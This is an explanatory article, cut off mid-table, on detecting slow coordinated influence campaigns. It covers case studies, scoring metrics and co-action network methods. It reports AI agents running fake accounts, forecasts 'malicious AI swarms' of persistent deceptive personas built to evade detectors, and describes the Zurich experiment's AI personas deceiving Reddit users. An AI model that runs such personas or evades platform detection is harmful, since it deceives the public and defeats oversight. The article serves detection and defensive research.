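# Detecting slow, low-volume coordinated influence campaigns

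## What is a slow influence campaign, and how does it differ from spam?

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Some operations use spam networks, which may post the same text thousands of times in an hour, so anyone who searches for that text finds the whole network. A slow campaign may instead use twenty accounts, each with a name, a photograph and a few years of history. Each account posts one remark a week about a coming election, all worded differently, for a total of 1,040 posts in a year. No account looks odd on its own, and readers can't see anything that connects them.

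A slow campaign is an influence operation whose accounts each act rarely, far apart in time, or both, however large the operation is. The people who run the accounts are called operators, and each invented identity, with its name, history and voice, is called a persona. Platforms search for these campaigns in their own records, AI companies search the requests sent to their models, and outside researchers mostly rely on public posts. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from a fake profile photograph to an automated pipeline for text, images and video.

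### Covert, coordinated, automated

The best-known official term is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB. Facebook introduced it in July 2018 when announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, trace how the platforms' definitions have shifted since. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term for "particularly sophisticated forms of Inauthentic Behavior" in which "false identities are central to the operation" and whose operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Inauthentic behaviour itself is, roughly, the use of a network of fake accounts, Pages or groups under common control to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement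 of its rules.

An earlier version of Meta's definition of CIB also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, gave information operations the same aim in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, calling them "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since deleted this condition and replaced "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities". CIB now includes campaigns that are not influence operations, because it does not require a political aim. It also probably excludes some influence operations, such as a ministry secretly paying real bloggers to post under their own names.

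Other companies define these campaigns differently. Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation covered only manipulation that the company could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Reddit classifies influence campaigns as content manipulation, along with spam and vote manipulation. Takedown totals from different companies therefore measure different things.

People also tend to confuse automation, coordination and deception, which causes much of the confusion about detection. An account that posts earthquake readings every few minutes is automated, but it isn't part of a campaign and doesn't hide anything. Protest movements and boycotts coordinate, often intensely, and Mannocci and colleagues cite the Arab uprisings of 2011 as an example that organisers built largely on social media. A lone person arguing under an invented name deceives others without coordinating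 with anyone.

An influence operation, as defined here, must be organised and concealed, but it need not be automated, so a detector that looks for bots may miss a slow campaign. A detector that looks for coordination will flag fan clubs and activists as readily as covert networks, so evidence of deception has to come from another source.

### Ways of being slow

The simplest way is to post little. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, found that these accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Its *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that they also post at a slower pace, and that more of the pro-Russia accounts now go silent for a long stretch each day, as a person would while sleeping.

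An account with long gaps between posts doesn't necessarily have a low total, since it can post thirty times in a week and then nothing for a year. Two Six Technologies saw operators revive old accounts for new campaigns, including one from 2024 with an American identity that shared a video smearing the Armenian prime minister around his country's elections. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and judged that the makers were probably storing them to use once they no longer looked new. Meta treats that case as fraud, so it is evidence of a supply of aged accounts, not of a political campaign.

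A campaign may also have few accounts. One Russian-linked network that Meta removed in 2026 had ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts, and its Pages had about 1,300 followers. A small campaign isn't necessarily slow, since ten accounts can post all day, and this network also bought advertisements. But like a slow campaign, a small one leaves investigators little evidence. Most methods for finding coordination compare pairs of accounts, and ten accounts make only 45 pairs, compared with 499,500 for 1,000 accounts.

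Some operators open or buy an account, post a single item or push a single story, and then abandon it, leaving no posting history to compare with other accounts. Two Six Technologies calls these burner accounts and excludes them from its study. It also excludes deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics and never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. Its finding that posting has slowed therefore comes from the more visible accounts.

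The last way is to place an article in an outlet the operators don't run, which requires no account. Meta describes a network that placed favourable coverage of Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, in American "pay-to-play" news sites, which publish for money. The network then promoted an article with advertisements, which Meta could see. Without the advertisements, the trace would have been a byline and any correspondence the outlet's editors kept.

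A slow campaign can still be large. Five thousand personas that each post once a week produce 260,000 posts a year, enough to shift the apparent balance of opinion on a minor topic, and each persona would still look like a person who doesn't use social media much. Operators can also run high-volume and low-volume campaigns at the same time. Meta reports that the operators of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation known for its volume, kept that volume up while they started a set of smaller campaigns that used different tactics.

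### What a spam filter counts

Spam filters rely largely on counts, such as how often an account posts, which work well against high-volume networks. For example, a filter might stop any account that posts more than fifty times in an hour. A persona in a slow campaign might post only once a week. To catch it by posting rate alone, the platform would have to lower the limit until it stopped nearly everyone.

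The filter also counts duplicates. It reduces each post to a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, and counts how often each code appears. Five thousand copies of one line produce a single code with a count of 5,000, while the twenty personas' 1,040 posts produce 1,040 codes with a count of one each. Looser versions catch posts that share most of their words, but when a language model writes each post from scratch, the posts may share few words beyond those that anyone discussing the topic would use. Comparing meanings instead of words helps only to a limited extent, because honest supporters of a cause also express similar views.

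Filters also check for bursts of new accounts, such as several hundred registrations from one place in one afternoon. This check is less useful when the accounts are years old or the operators acquired them one at a time.

Posting quietly limits engagement. In Two Six Technologies' data, the typical account drew one like, share or other engagement for every three to fifty posts. Most of the engagement went to about fifteen pro-Russia accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which also wrote much of the original material. In 2026, 72% of their posts contained original content, against 10% for the whole set of accounts, so most of the network's posts are still reposts. Two accounts that keep reposting the same things can be linked even if both post too slowly to exceed a rate limit.

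Platforms have more than spam filters. Meta says it identified all the networks in its 2026 report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and analysis of the connections between accounts, and it concludes that these methods still work against operations that use AI. The report is good evidence about the networks Meta caught, but it can't include those that evaded the same methods, and slow campaigns are the most likely to have done so.

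### Patience used to cost wages

Slow campaigns are an old idea, but they used to take a lot of labour. Swed and Giemza write in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that the Russian effort around the 2016 US election employed hundreds of workers at a troll farm in St Petersburg to run its bots and fake accounts. Someone had to remember what each persona had said, keep its manner consistent and write its next post. If each persona posted only once a week, a worker needed dozens of them to fill a working day, each with a different voice. Copying saved labour and filled the platforms with copies, which is probably why early detectors concentrated on them.

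Language models remove most of the effort of wording posts, and AI agents could remove much of the effort of running the accounts as well. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, carries out the steps and adjusts to the results. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

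Persistent memory matters most for slow campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that stay in a community for long periods and gradually shift its discussion, which human staff could do only at great cost. They also explain why current detectors would struggle. Detectors generally look for activity that is too similar across accounts to have likely come from independent people, and agents with varied slang and irregular rhythms would show less of that similarity. These are forecasts of what swarms "could" and "may" do, and the researchers say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms rank and moderate content.

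*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same contributors, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It distinguishes swarms from the more familiar cases of people producing content with AI help and centrally managed networks of synthetic personas. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations first, in which human strategists and local-language specialists provide judgement and context while models translate, produce variations and maintain the personas. That seems the safer prediction, partly because it requires little that is new.

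The strongest public report of AI agents running fake accounts came from The New York Times in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials said state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used agents built on Chinese open-source models to operate thousands of fake accounts. The agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating the message. One of the firms, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, ran roughly 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israeli elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational, and that the agents' comments had done little to raise engagement.

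If Sellek's figures are right, working accounts were the scarce input, since text cost almost nothing by then and nine in ten accounts were useless. That would fit with Two Six Technologies' findings on X, where the number of inauthentic accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each of Russia and China from 2024 to 2026. The company concludes that these actors are not widely using AI agents to create accounts, and suggests that they lack the skill or that X's defences are good enough. It thinks they probably use AI for images and translation instead. This conflicts somewhat with the report of Chinese agents opening accounts by themselves, though a single state-backed group could do so without noticeably changing totals of that size.

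Meta was more guarded than the newspaper. In August 2026 it wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors deploy agents at scale. It had removed an Israeli commercial network of 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and a few Pages. Automated clusters in the network used an AI service to mass-produce relevant comments under the network's main accounts.

The campaigns in these reports are fast and numerous. The agents filled their profiles quickly, and the comment clusters existed to inflate engagement. In the data from X, the accounts that have slowed down show no sign of being run by agents. Patient personas run by agents over years are still a forecast, but a reasonable one, since slow accounts and agent-run accounts now exist separately. It is also unclear whether such personas would change many minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative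 AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

### How to read a detector's score

Researchers use a few standard measures to report how well a detector works, and a small example helps explain them. If five of 100 accounts belong to a campaign, the base rate, or the share of all accounts that belong to campaigns, is 5%. Ground truth is reliable knowledge of which five accounts those are, and researchers need it to score a detector.

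The detector ranks the accounts from most to least suspicious, and the five campaign accounts rank 2nd, 4th, 10th, 15th and 20th. An analyst flags the top ten, which include three of the campaign's accounts. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, is therefore 30%, and recall, the share of the campaign's accounts that the analyst flagged, is 60%. Flagging the top twenty instead would raise recall to 100% and lower precision to 25%.

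Two further measures cover the whole ranking, with no cut-off. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign account above a random genuine one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The example has 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. The genuine account ranks higher in 1 + 2 + 7 + 11 + 15 = 36 of them, so the AUC is (475 − 36) ÷ 475 = 0.92. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank where a campaign account appears, which here is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/10 + 4/15 + 5/20) ÷ 5 = 0.36.

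The result changes if genuine accounts are added until there are 10,000, while the five campaign accounts, the detector and its suspicion threshold stay the same. If the detector misjudges genuine people at the same rate as before, the flagged list grows from ten accounts to about 740, and three of them still belong to the campaign.

| Measure | 5 campaign accounts in 100 | 5 campaign accounts in 10,000 |
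|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 30% | 0.4% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average precision | 0.36 | 0.006 |

AUC and recall don't depend on how many genuine accounts there are, but precision and average precision fall sharply as that number grows. A study that reports only an AUC of 0.92 may therefore describe a detector that, on a real platform, would flag almost no one but innocent people.

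The term "average precision" can also mislead. Two Six Technologies reports an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%, meaning ordinary precision and recall averaged over its several models, not the ranking measure above. How the 86% would change across all of X depends on the number of genuine accounts in the test data, which the company's public summary doesn't give.

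## How have quiet campaigns been caught?

Investigators have published enough about three covert efforts to trace each from the first lead to the rest of the network. Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that planted forged stories from 2014 until at least 2020. PeaceData was a fake news outlet that Facebook exposed in 2020. In the Zurich experiment, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI-written personas on Reddit in 2024 and 2025, then disclosed the accounts.

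### Secondary Infektion: a new account for every story

Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) at the network-analysis company Graphika published the fullest account of Secondary Infektion, *Exposing Secondary Infektion*. They counted at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums. That is an average of about eight pieces per site over six years, although Medium and Reddit received far more than most. Typical stories alleged that opponents of Brexit were plotting to kill Boris Johnson, or that Angela Merkel was an alcoholic. The operators often supported these stories with forged letters or screenshots.

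In most cases the operators opened an account, posted one version of a story and abandoned the account, usually within an hour. Graphika's *The Techniques* describes an account on a German forum about China that existed for seven minutes. The operators also hid behind proxy servers, used internet-based phone numbers and disguised their language settings. Constantly changing accounts limited their audience, because each new account started with no followers. Almost none of the stories drew measurable engagement.

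The first lead came from Facebook. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, Gleicher (May 2019) announced that the company had removed 16 Facebook accounts, four Pages and one Instagram account. About 1,100 accounts followed the Pages. He credited "ongoing internal investigations" into suspected Russian networks and mentioned neither a tip nor an automated detector.

On Facebook, the operators also broke their own rule of using each account only once. Two of their accounts impersonated real British citizens and a third impersonated an EU citizen. All three people had links to parliamentary work, and the accounts copied their photographs and their posts about sports and restaurants. A platform can examine much more in an account with a history than in one that lasts seven minutes, which may be why the case began on Facebook.

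Shortly before the takedown, Facebook gave the account names to the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *Operation "Secondary Infektion"* (Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the lab started from those names and used public posts to trace related activity. For example, one of the Facebook accounts had shared a meme in three groups on 2 August 2018. The meme contained a fake tweet in which US Senator Marco Rubio accused British intelligence of planning to use deepfakes to help the Democrats. It came from the website Funnyjunk, where someone had opened an account the day before, posted the meme and never used the account again. On 3 August an article based on the same fake tweet appeared on forums in Berlin, San Francisco, Pakistan and Australia.

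By repeating this for other stories, the lab went from 16 accounts to scores of fake profiles on more than 30 platforms. It also began to treat single-use accounts as a clue, because it kept finding suspicious articles by authors who had registered that day and never posted again. Many honest people also open an account to post once, so the lab relied on this clue only alongside other evidence.

### From one story to the next

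In October 2019, ahead of a British general election, anonymous accounts began to spread leaked, unredacted documents from trade talks between the UK and the US. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks*, noticed that they spread the documents much as Secondary Infektion had spread its forgeries. He thought the similarities were too close to be a coincidence but didn't prove who was responsible, since someone else could have copied the method.

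Graphika shared its information with Reddit, which banned 61 accounts on 6 December and attributed the leak to the same operation. Nimmo (2019) reports in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* that 38 of those accounts had no connection with the leak or with any story researchers had already exposed. Reddit left the accounts visible so that outsiders could study them, and Graphika used them to identify 44 stories the operation had launched over three years.

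Someone opened one of these accounts, McDownes, on a morning in March 2019, used it 70 seconds later to comment on an article about corruption in Eastern Europe, and never used it again. The comment linked to a Medium post by "Tony Sealy", whose account had no other posts. The post claimed to reveal a list of Ukrainians whom the American ambassador had protected from prosecution, with a screenshot as evidence. Reverse image searches on Google and Yandex found no earlier copy of the screenshot. The same post had appeared on the same day, under the same name, on four other sites, so the single Reddit comment led to five more accounts.

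Investigators could get no further, because nothing connected Tony Sealy to the author of the next forgery. To link one story to another, they needed one of the few personas that the operators had kept using. The earliest and most prolific, which Graphika calls the Blue Man, had accounts on six Russian-language blog forums. Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas* describes a forged letter about an Ebola outbreak in Ukraine that the Blue Man posted in October 2014. The same forgery tied the persona to an apparently single-use account, which posted it in English on a medical forum.

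Where no such persona existed, Graphika matched stories by their common features: single-use accounts, forged documents, the same combinations of websites and the same language errors. The team worked from November 2019 to May 2020 and kept only the items it was highly confident about. Nimmo and colleagues say the set is therefore probably incomplete. Other teams were using the same pattern to find new posts by April 2020, which suggests that it was distinctive. But the set would have excluded stories that didn't fit the pattern, including any that the same operators produced in another style.

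### What the filters and readers saw

Reddit's automated systems had been removing the operation's posts for years. In September 2017, for example, an automated moderator deleted a story about Catalan separatists from a forum about Spain because the author's account was 21 minutes old. Nimmo found that Reddit's systems had blocked many of the operation's stories as suspected spam as soon as they appeared. None of this exposed the campaign, and Facebook's first takedown came more than 19 months after the Catalan story was deleted.

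The filter worked as intended, since a rule about new accounts only determines whether a post gets through. To find the campaign, someone would have had to look for what the deleted posts had in common. Deleting them also made that harder later, and Graphika thinks moderation has probably erased a significant part of the operation's archive.

People noticed individual posts too. Forum users mocked the stories and called their authors Russian trolls. In 2016, the operators forged a letter in the name of Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister. She found the fake and publicly corrected its English. But each of them had seen only a story or two, and a poor forgery on a minor forum doesn't look like part of a six-year operation.

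### PeaceData: a tip about a website

PeaceData, which claimed to be an independent news organisation, was small but not slow. Its two Facebook Pages typically posted between one and five times a day, and between February and August 2020 its website published more than 500 articles in English and more than 200 in Arabic. Some were copied from other sites, and others were written by freelancers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. One advertisement offered them $75 an article. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), in *IRA Again*, called it the smallest effort yet exposed with links to Russia's Internet Research Agency.

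According to Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the company began investigating after the FBI passed on information about the network's activity off Facebook, and it found 13 accounts and the two Pages. Its automated systems had already disabled some of the fake accounts. Facebook doesn't explain how the FBI knew about the network.

Facebook then gave the network to Graphika, which looked for the same personas elsewhere. This was much easier than with Secondary Infektion, because PeaceData needed visible personas to recruit writers. Its website had a staff page with names and photographs, and searches for those names turned up saved copies of deleted Twitter profiles, traces of LinkedIn accounts and job advertisements on freelancing sites. Graphika found about as many accounts on Twitter and LinkedIn as Facebook had found on its own platform. It also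 used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for searching public posts, to list the groups where the persona Alex Lacusta, supposedly an editor, had shared PeaceData articles.

The profile photographs supported the finding that the staff were invented. The operators had used a type of image generator that places the eyes at the same point in every face, and when Graphika overlaid the portraits of six supposed colleagues, their eyes lined up. Two of the portraits also had spectacles whose two sides didn't match. Nimmo and colleagues concluded with high confidence that all six faces were artificial. However, Graphika already had Facebook's list when it ran the test. A search for such faces across a whole platform would also have found genuine users who had chosen an artificial portrait.

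PeaceData uploaded its first articles in December 2019 and opened its first Facebook Page in May 2020. When Facebook announced the takedown on 1 September 2020, the English-language Page had only about 200 followers. Facebook might have found the network without the FBI's information, since its systems were already disabling accounts, but it would have had very little activity on its own platform to work from.

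### The Zurich experiment: AI personas on Reddit

The University of Zurich team chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. A language model wrote the comments, and the researchers checked each one for harmful content before it appeared. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

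The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments over roughly four months. The researchers later disclosed 34 accounts. If those accounts wrote all the comments, they averaged about 52 each, or three a week, an unremarkable rate for a Reddit user.

Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program'*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. That is an account-level recall of 62%. The order of events is somewhat unclear, according to the article, so Reddit may not have removed all 21 while the experiment was still running. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said only that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts".

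Even if the removals came early, the 62% may overstate how well Reddit detected the campaign, because the platform may have removed the accounts for ordinary reasons, such as being new or breaking a forum's rules, without recognising that a language model was writing for them. Precision is also unknown. The researchers finished the study despite losing 21 accounts. Reddit said it hadn't known about the project beforehand, so it had apparently not linked the accounts it caught to the 13 it missed.

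The case came to light because the researchers disclosed it. BGR reports that after the study ended, they contacted the forum's moderators to begin a "debrief". The moderators told their community on 26 April 2025, and Reddit then banned the remaining accounts. An operator with a political aim would have had no reason to contact the moderators, and it is unclear how long the 13 accounts would have lasted if the researchers had not done so.

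The dispute that followed was about consent. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cited warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators objected that the team had manipulated people instead of observing them. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication.

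The researchers later apologised. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data, while Reddit removed the comments. Those were reasonable responses to the complaint, but they make it harder to use the comments for testing detectors. Researchers seldom have a complete list, supplied by the operators themselves, of AI-written personas that posted among real people.

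### Where the first leads came from

There is no public evidence that an automated detector started any of these cases. An FBI tip started the PeaceData investigation, and the Zurich team disclosed its own accounts. The origin of the Secondary Infektion case is less clear. Facebook's investigators were already looking for Russian networks, and an automated signal, a connection with an earlier takedown or a suspicion about one profile could have drawn them to those 16 accounts.

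Facebook described three other networks in the same two announcements. It found one from Russia partly by following up on accounts it had removed earlier that year, and it credited internal investigations with finding the other two, from the United States and Pakistan. It didn't credit an automated detector with the first lead in any of the three cases. Automated systems had already disabled some of the Russian and American networks' accounts before Facebook exposed the networks, as with PeaceData, but people identified the campaigns. The Russian case shows that investigators can also use accounts a platform has already removed to find others connected to them.

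This evidence is probably skewed, since companies report on the campaigns their staff investigate. If a filter removed every account in a small campaign, nobody might ever learn it had existed. AI companies have also begun to find operations through the requests people send to their models, which gives investigators a starting point they didn't have in 2019 or 2020.

Operators' mistakes and habits mattered much more during investigations than in starting them. Secondary Infektion's operators reused names and whole articles across sites, and PeaceData's operators published a list of its staff. None of the cases clearly began with an operator's mistake, although the trade leak comes close. The people who spread the leaked documents used a method that DFRLab had described publicly four months earlier, and Nimmo recognised it.

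Those habits would help less against personas like the ones in Zurich, whose comments replied to particular people and needn't have contained a foreign speaker's errors. There is also no public example of anyone tracing one Zurich account to another, because the researchers supplied the list. The case therefore shows that Reddit could catch some of the accounts, but not whether an investigator who started with one could have found the rest.

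The table measures the time from the earliest activity that investigators found to the first public exposure. Secondary Infektion is not the only campaign with a long delay. Graphika mentions an Iranian network that operated sporadically from 2011 until Facebook exposed it in 2020.

| Case | First lead | How investigators found the rest | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary Infektion | Facebook's internal investigation; trigger not public | Same forgeries, names and articles on other sites; later, the operation's habits | 5 years 4 months |
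| Secondary Infektion's 38 further Reddit accounts | Trade documents spread in a familiar way | Graphika shared its findings and Reddit identified the accounts | About 3 years |
| PeaceData | FBI information about activity outside Facebook | Facebook's investigation, then searches for the personas' names | Under 9 months |
| Zurich experiment | The researchers' own disclosure | The researchers supplied the list | About 5 months |

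## Can accounts be linked by what they share?

In the Secondary Infektion case, investigators linked accounts by hand when they found the same forgery under two names. Software can compare every pair of accounts in a large collection in a similar way. Researchers call it a co-action when two accounts do the same thing to the same object, such as sharing the same link or reposting the same post. A coordination network is a graph that links accounts whose co-actions or similarity exceed a set level. Most published detection methods build such a network, according to *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025).

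The approach looks promising against campaigns that use language models because it doesn't depend on wording. Operators who want people to visit a website have to link to it, however they phrase the post. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out the standard version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021) and applied it to five campaigns, on subjects such as US elections and the Hong Kong protests. They conjectured that even paraphrased posts would probably carry the same hashtags.

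### The method by hand

Researchers first count how often each account used each item. They usually build separate networks for hashtags, links and reposts, so this example uses only hashtags. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 accounts, and three of them, A, B and C, used four hashtags between them.

| Hashtag | Accounts using it, out of 1,000 | Weight | Uses by A | Uses by B | Uses by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
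| #election | 500 | 1.099 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| #debate | 250 | 1.609 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| #housing | 100 | 2.398 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| #harbourbridge | 10 | 4.615 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half the collection used #election, so two accounts that both used it have little in common. Only ten accounts used #harbourbridge. The weights reflect this difference through a formula from text search called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, use this version:

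weight of an item = ln(1 + *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of accounts in the collection and *n* is the number that used the item. The weight of #harbourbridge is ln(1 + 1,000 ÷ 10) = ln(101) = 4.615. Multiplying each account's counts by the weights gives a list of four numbers per account:

- A: 3.296, 0, 0, 4.615
- B: 0, 1.609, 0, 4.615
- C: 3.296, 0, 2.398, 0

The next step compares each pair of accounts' lists by cosine similarity. This measure multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

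A and B have only #harbourbridge in common, so the sum is 4.615 × 4.615 = 21.30. Their lengths are 5.67 and 4.89, so their similarity is 21.30 ÷ (5.67 × 4.89) = 0.77. A and C have only #election in common, and their similarity is 10.86 ÷ (5.67 × 4.08) = 0.47. B and C share nothing and score 0. Without the weights, A's similarity would have been 0.90 to C and 0.22 to B.

The last two steps are to prune weak links and look for clusters. A cut-off of 0.5 would leave only the link between A and B. In a full collection, the remaining links form clusters, in which a chain of links connects each account to all the others. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts that had reposted the same posts. An analyst then has to examine each cluster for evidence of deception.

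### Choosing what to prune

Early studies had no ground truth, so they chose strict cut-offs to avoid accusing genuine users. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested those cut-offs on operations from six countries whose accounts Twitter had identified. They built five networks based on reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, reposting the same people very quickly, and posting similar text. The average AUC ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Tuning the cut-offs to these operations raised the range to 0.52–0.72, but investigators of an unknown campaign have no labels for tuning.

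Luceri and colleagues got better results by pruning accounts instead of links. They ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many well-connected others. A genuine user may closely resemble one other person by chance, but an account in a large campaign tends to resemble dozens of others at least slightly. When they tuned both approaches, precision was 0.42 higher on average with account pruning than with link pruning, and recall was about the same.

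Ranking accounts by their links to one another probably helps less with small campaigns. In a network of ten accounts, each account can have at most nine links to the others, while each account in a genuine community of several hundred enthusiasts may have far more. The enthusiasts would then rank highest.

No single kind of sharing worked for every country. Shared links connected 77% of the Chinese operation's accounts but only 44% of the Cuban one's, while reposts connected 58% of the Chinese accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks, connecting two accounts if they were connected in any of the five, and reached an average AUC of 0.83. The merged network contained between 84% and 97% of each country's accounts. Those percentages seem to count every account with a connection in the network, so they are an upper limit on recall.

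Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues agree that looking at only one kind of co-action hides patterns, but they argue against merging. In their tests on two Twitter datasets, the merged network lost some of the communities in the separate networks. They prefer keeping each kind of co-action as a separate layer and searching all the layers together. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because merging can help rank individual accounts but removes the structure an investigator needs to see which accounts belong together.

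Researchers can also train a classifier on labelled accounts, using campaigns that have already been caught. Luceri and colleagues did this with the merged network and reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 across all six countries combined. In *IOHunter*, Minici (2025) combines language models with graph neural networks and reports better results than earlier methods, even with few labelled accounts.

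### The same similarity can mean different things

Silva and colleagues show why using a fixed similarity cut-off for every pair of accounts is a mistake, using two pairs from data on a Cuban operation. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off would treat them the same way. But chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

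People who post hundreds of times about one subject end up using its popular hashtags in similar proportions. Silva and colleagues estimate that two unconnected accounts would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 with ten hashtag uses each, and above 0.9 with 500 each. A fixed similarity cut-off therefore tends to flag busy enthusiasts and miss quiet accounts that share something unusual.

They replace the cut-off with a null model, a statistical picture of how much similarity chance, activity and popularity alone would produce. Imagine a long table with one row for each time an account used a hashtag. Shuffling the hashtag column while leaving the account column alone keeps each account as active as before and each hashtag as popular as before, but breaks any connection between them. Full shuffles take too much computing for every comparison, so the researchers approximate them by drawing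 random hashtags for accounts of each activity level. They make 100,000 draws for each combination of activity levels and calculate:

*p* = (1 + *β*) ÷ (1 + *B*)

*B* is the number of draws, and *β* is the number of draws in which the similarity was at least as high as the real one. If 499 of the 100,000 draws match or exceed the real similarity, *p* is 500 ÷ 100,001, or about 0.005. Adding one to each number keeps *p* above zero, and its lowest possible value is about 0.00001.

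A low *p* is evidence against chance, but it doesn't prove a campaign, because the null model ignores topics and communities. Two members of the same bird-watching club would also get a low *p*. The *p* above 0.9 for the more active Cuban pair means only that their hashtags provide no evidence either way, though Silva and colleagues conclude from it that the pair is probably not coordinated.

### Combining weak evidence

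Each pair of accounts can have up to three *p*-values, for reposts, hashtags and links. Silva and colleagues compare two ways of combining them, taking the smallest or multiplying them together. If one pair has values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03 and another has 0.01, 1 and 1, taking the smallest makes the second pair look more suspicious, at 0.01 against 0.03. Multiplying makes the first pair look far more suspicious, at 0.00006 against 0.01, because it takes all three modest coincidences into account.

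They then test four ways to score each account. The first two take the lowest value among all the accounts it shares an item with, or multiply those values together. The other two drop every link with a value above 0.05, then either count the account's remaining links or calculate its eigenvector centrality. Combined with the two ways of combining indicators, this makes eight variants. The products are rankings rather than true probabilities, because the indicators overlap and one post can include both a URL and a hashtag.

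Multiplying *p*-values across partners had the best average results, but it favours well-connected accounts. An account with two partners, each at the lowest possible *p* on a single indicator, scores 0.00001 × 0.00001, or 10⁻¹⁰. An account with a hundred partners, each at an unremarkable 0.5, scores about 10⁻³⁰ and ranks as much more suspicious. Someone looking for quiet accounts may therefore do better with the lowest single value, even though it had a lower average AUC.

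### A test on nine operations

The test used labelled data from Twitter, which once published the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in information operations. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, collected genuine accounts to compare with those in 26 of these operations. For each date on which a campaign account used a hashtag, they looked for other accounts that had used it that day and saved up to 100 of their posts. This gave them more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

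These data have some known problems. The campaign accounts have complete histories, often covering years, while a control account may have only a day's posts. Some control accounts may belong to spammers, so a correct detection would be counted as a mistake. Campaign accounts that never used hashtags may have no suitable controls at all. The labels cover only operations that Twitter caught.

Silva and colleagues could use nine of the 26 operations, with about 152,000 accounts in total. The best variant, which multiplies at both steps, had a mean AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied widely.

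| Operation | Labelled accounts | Left after filtering | AUC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 (82%) | 1.00 |
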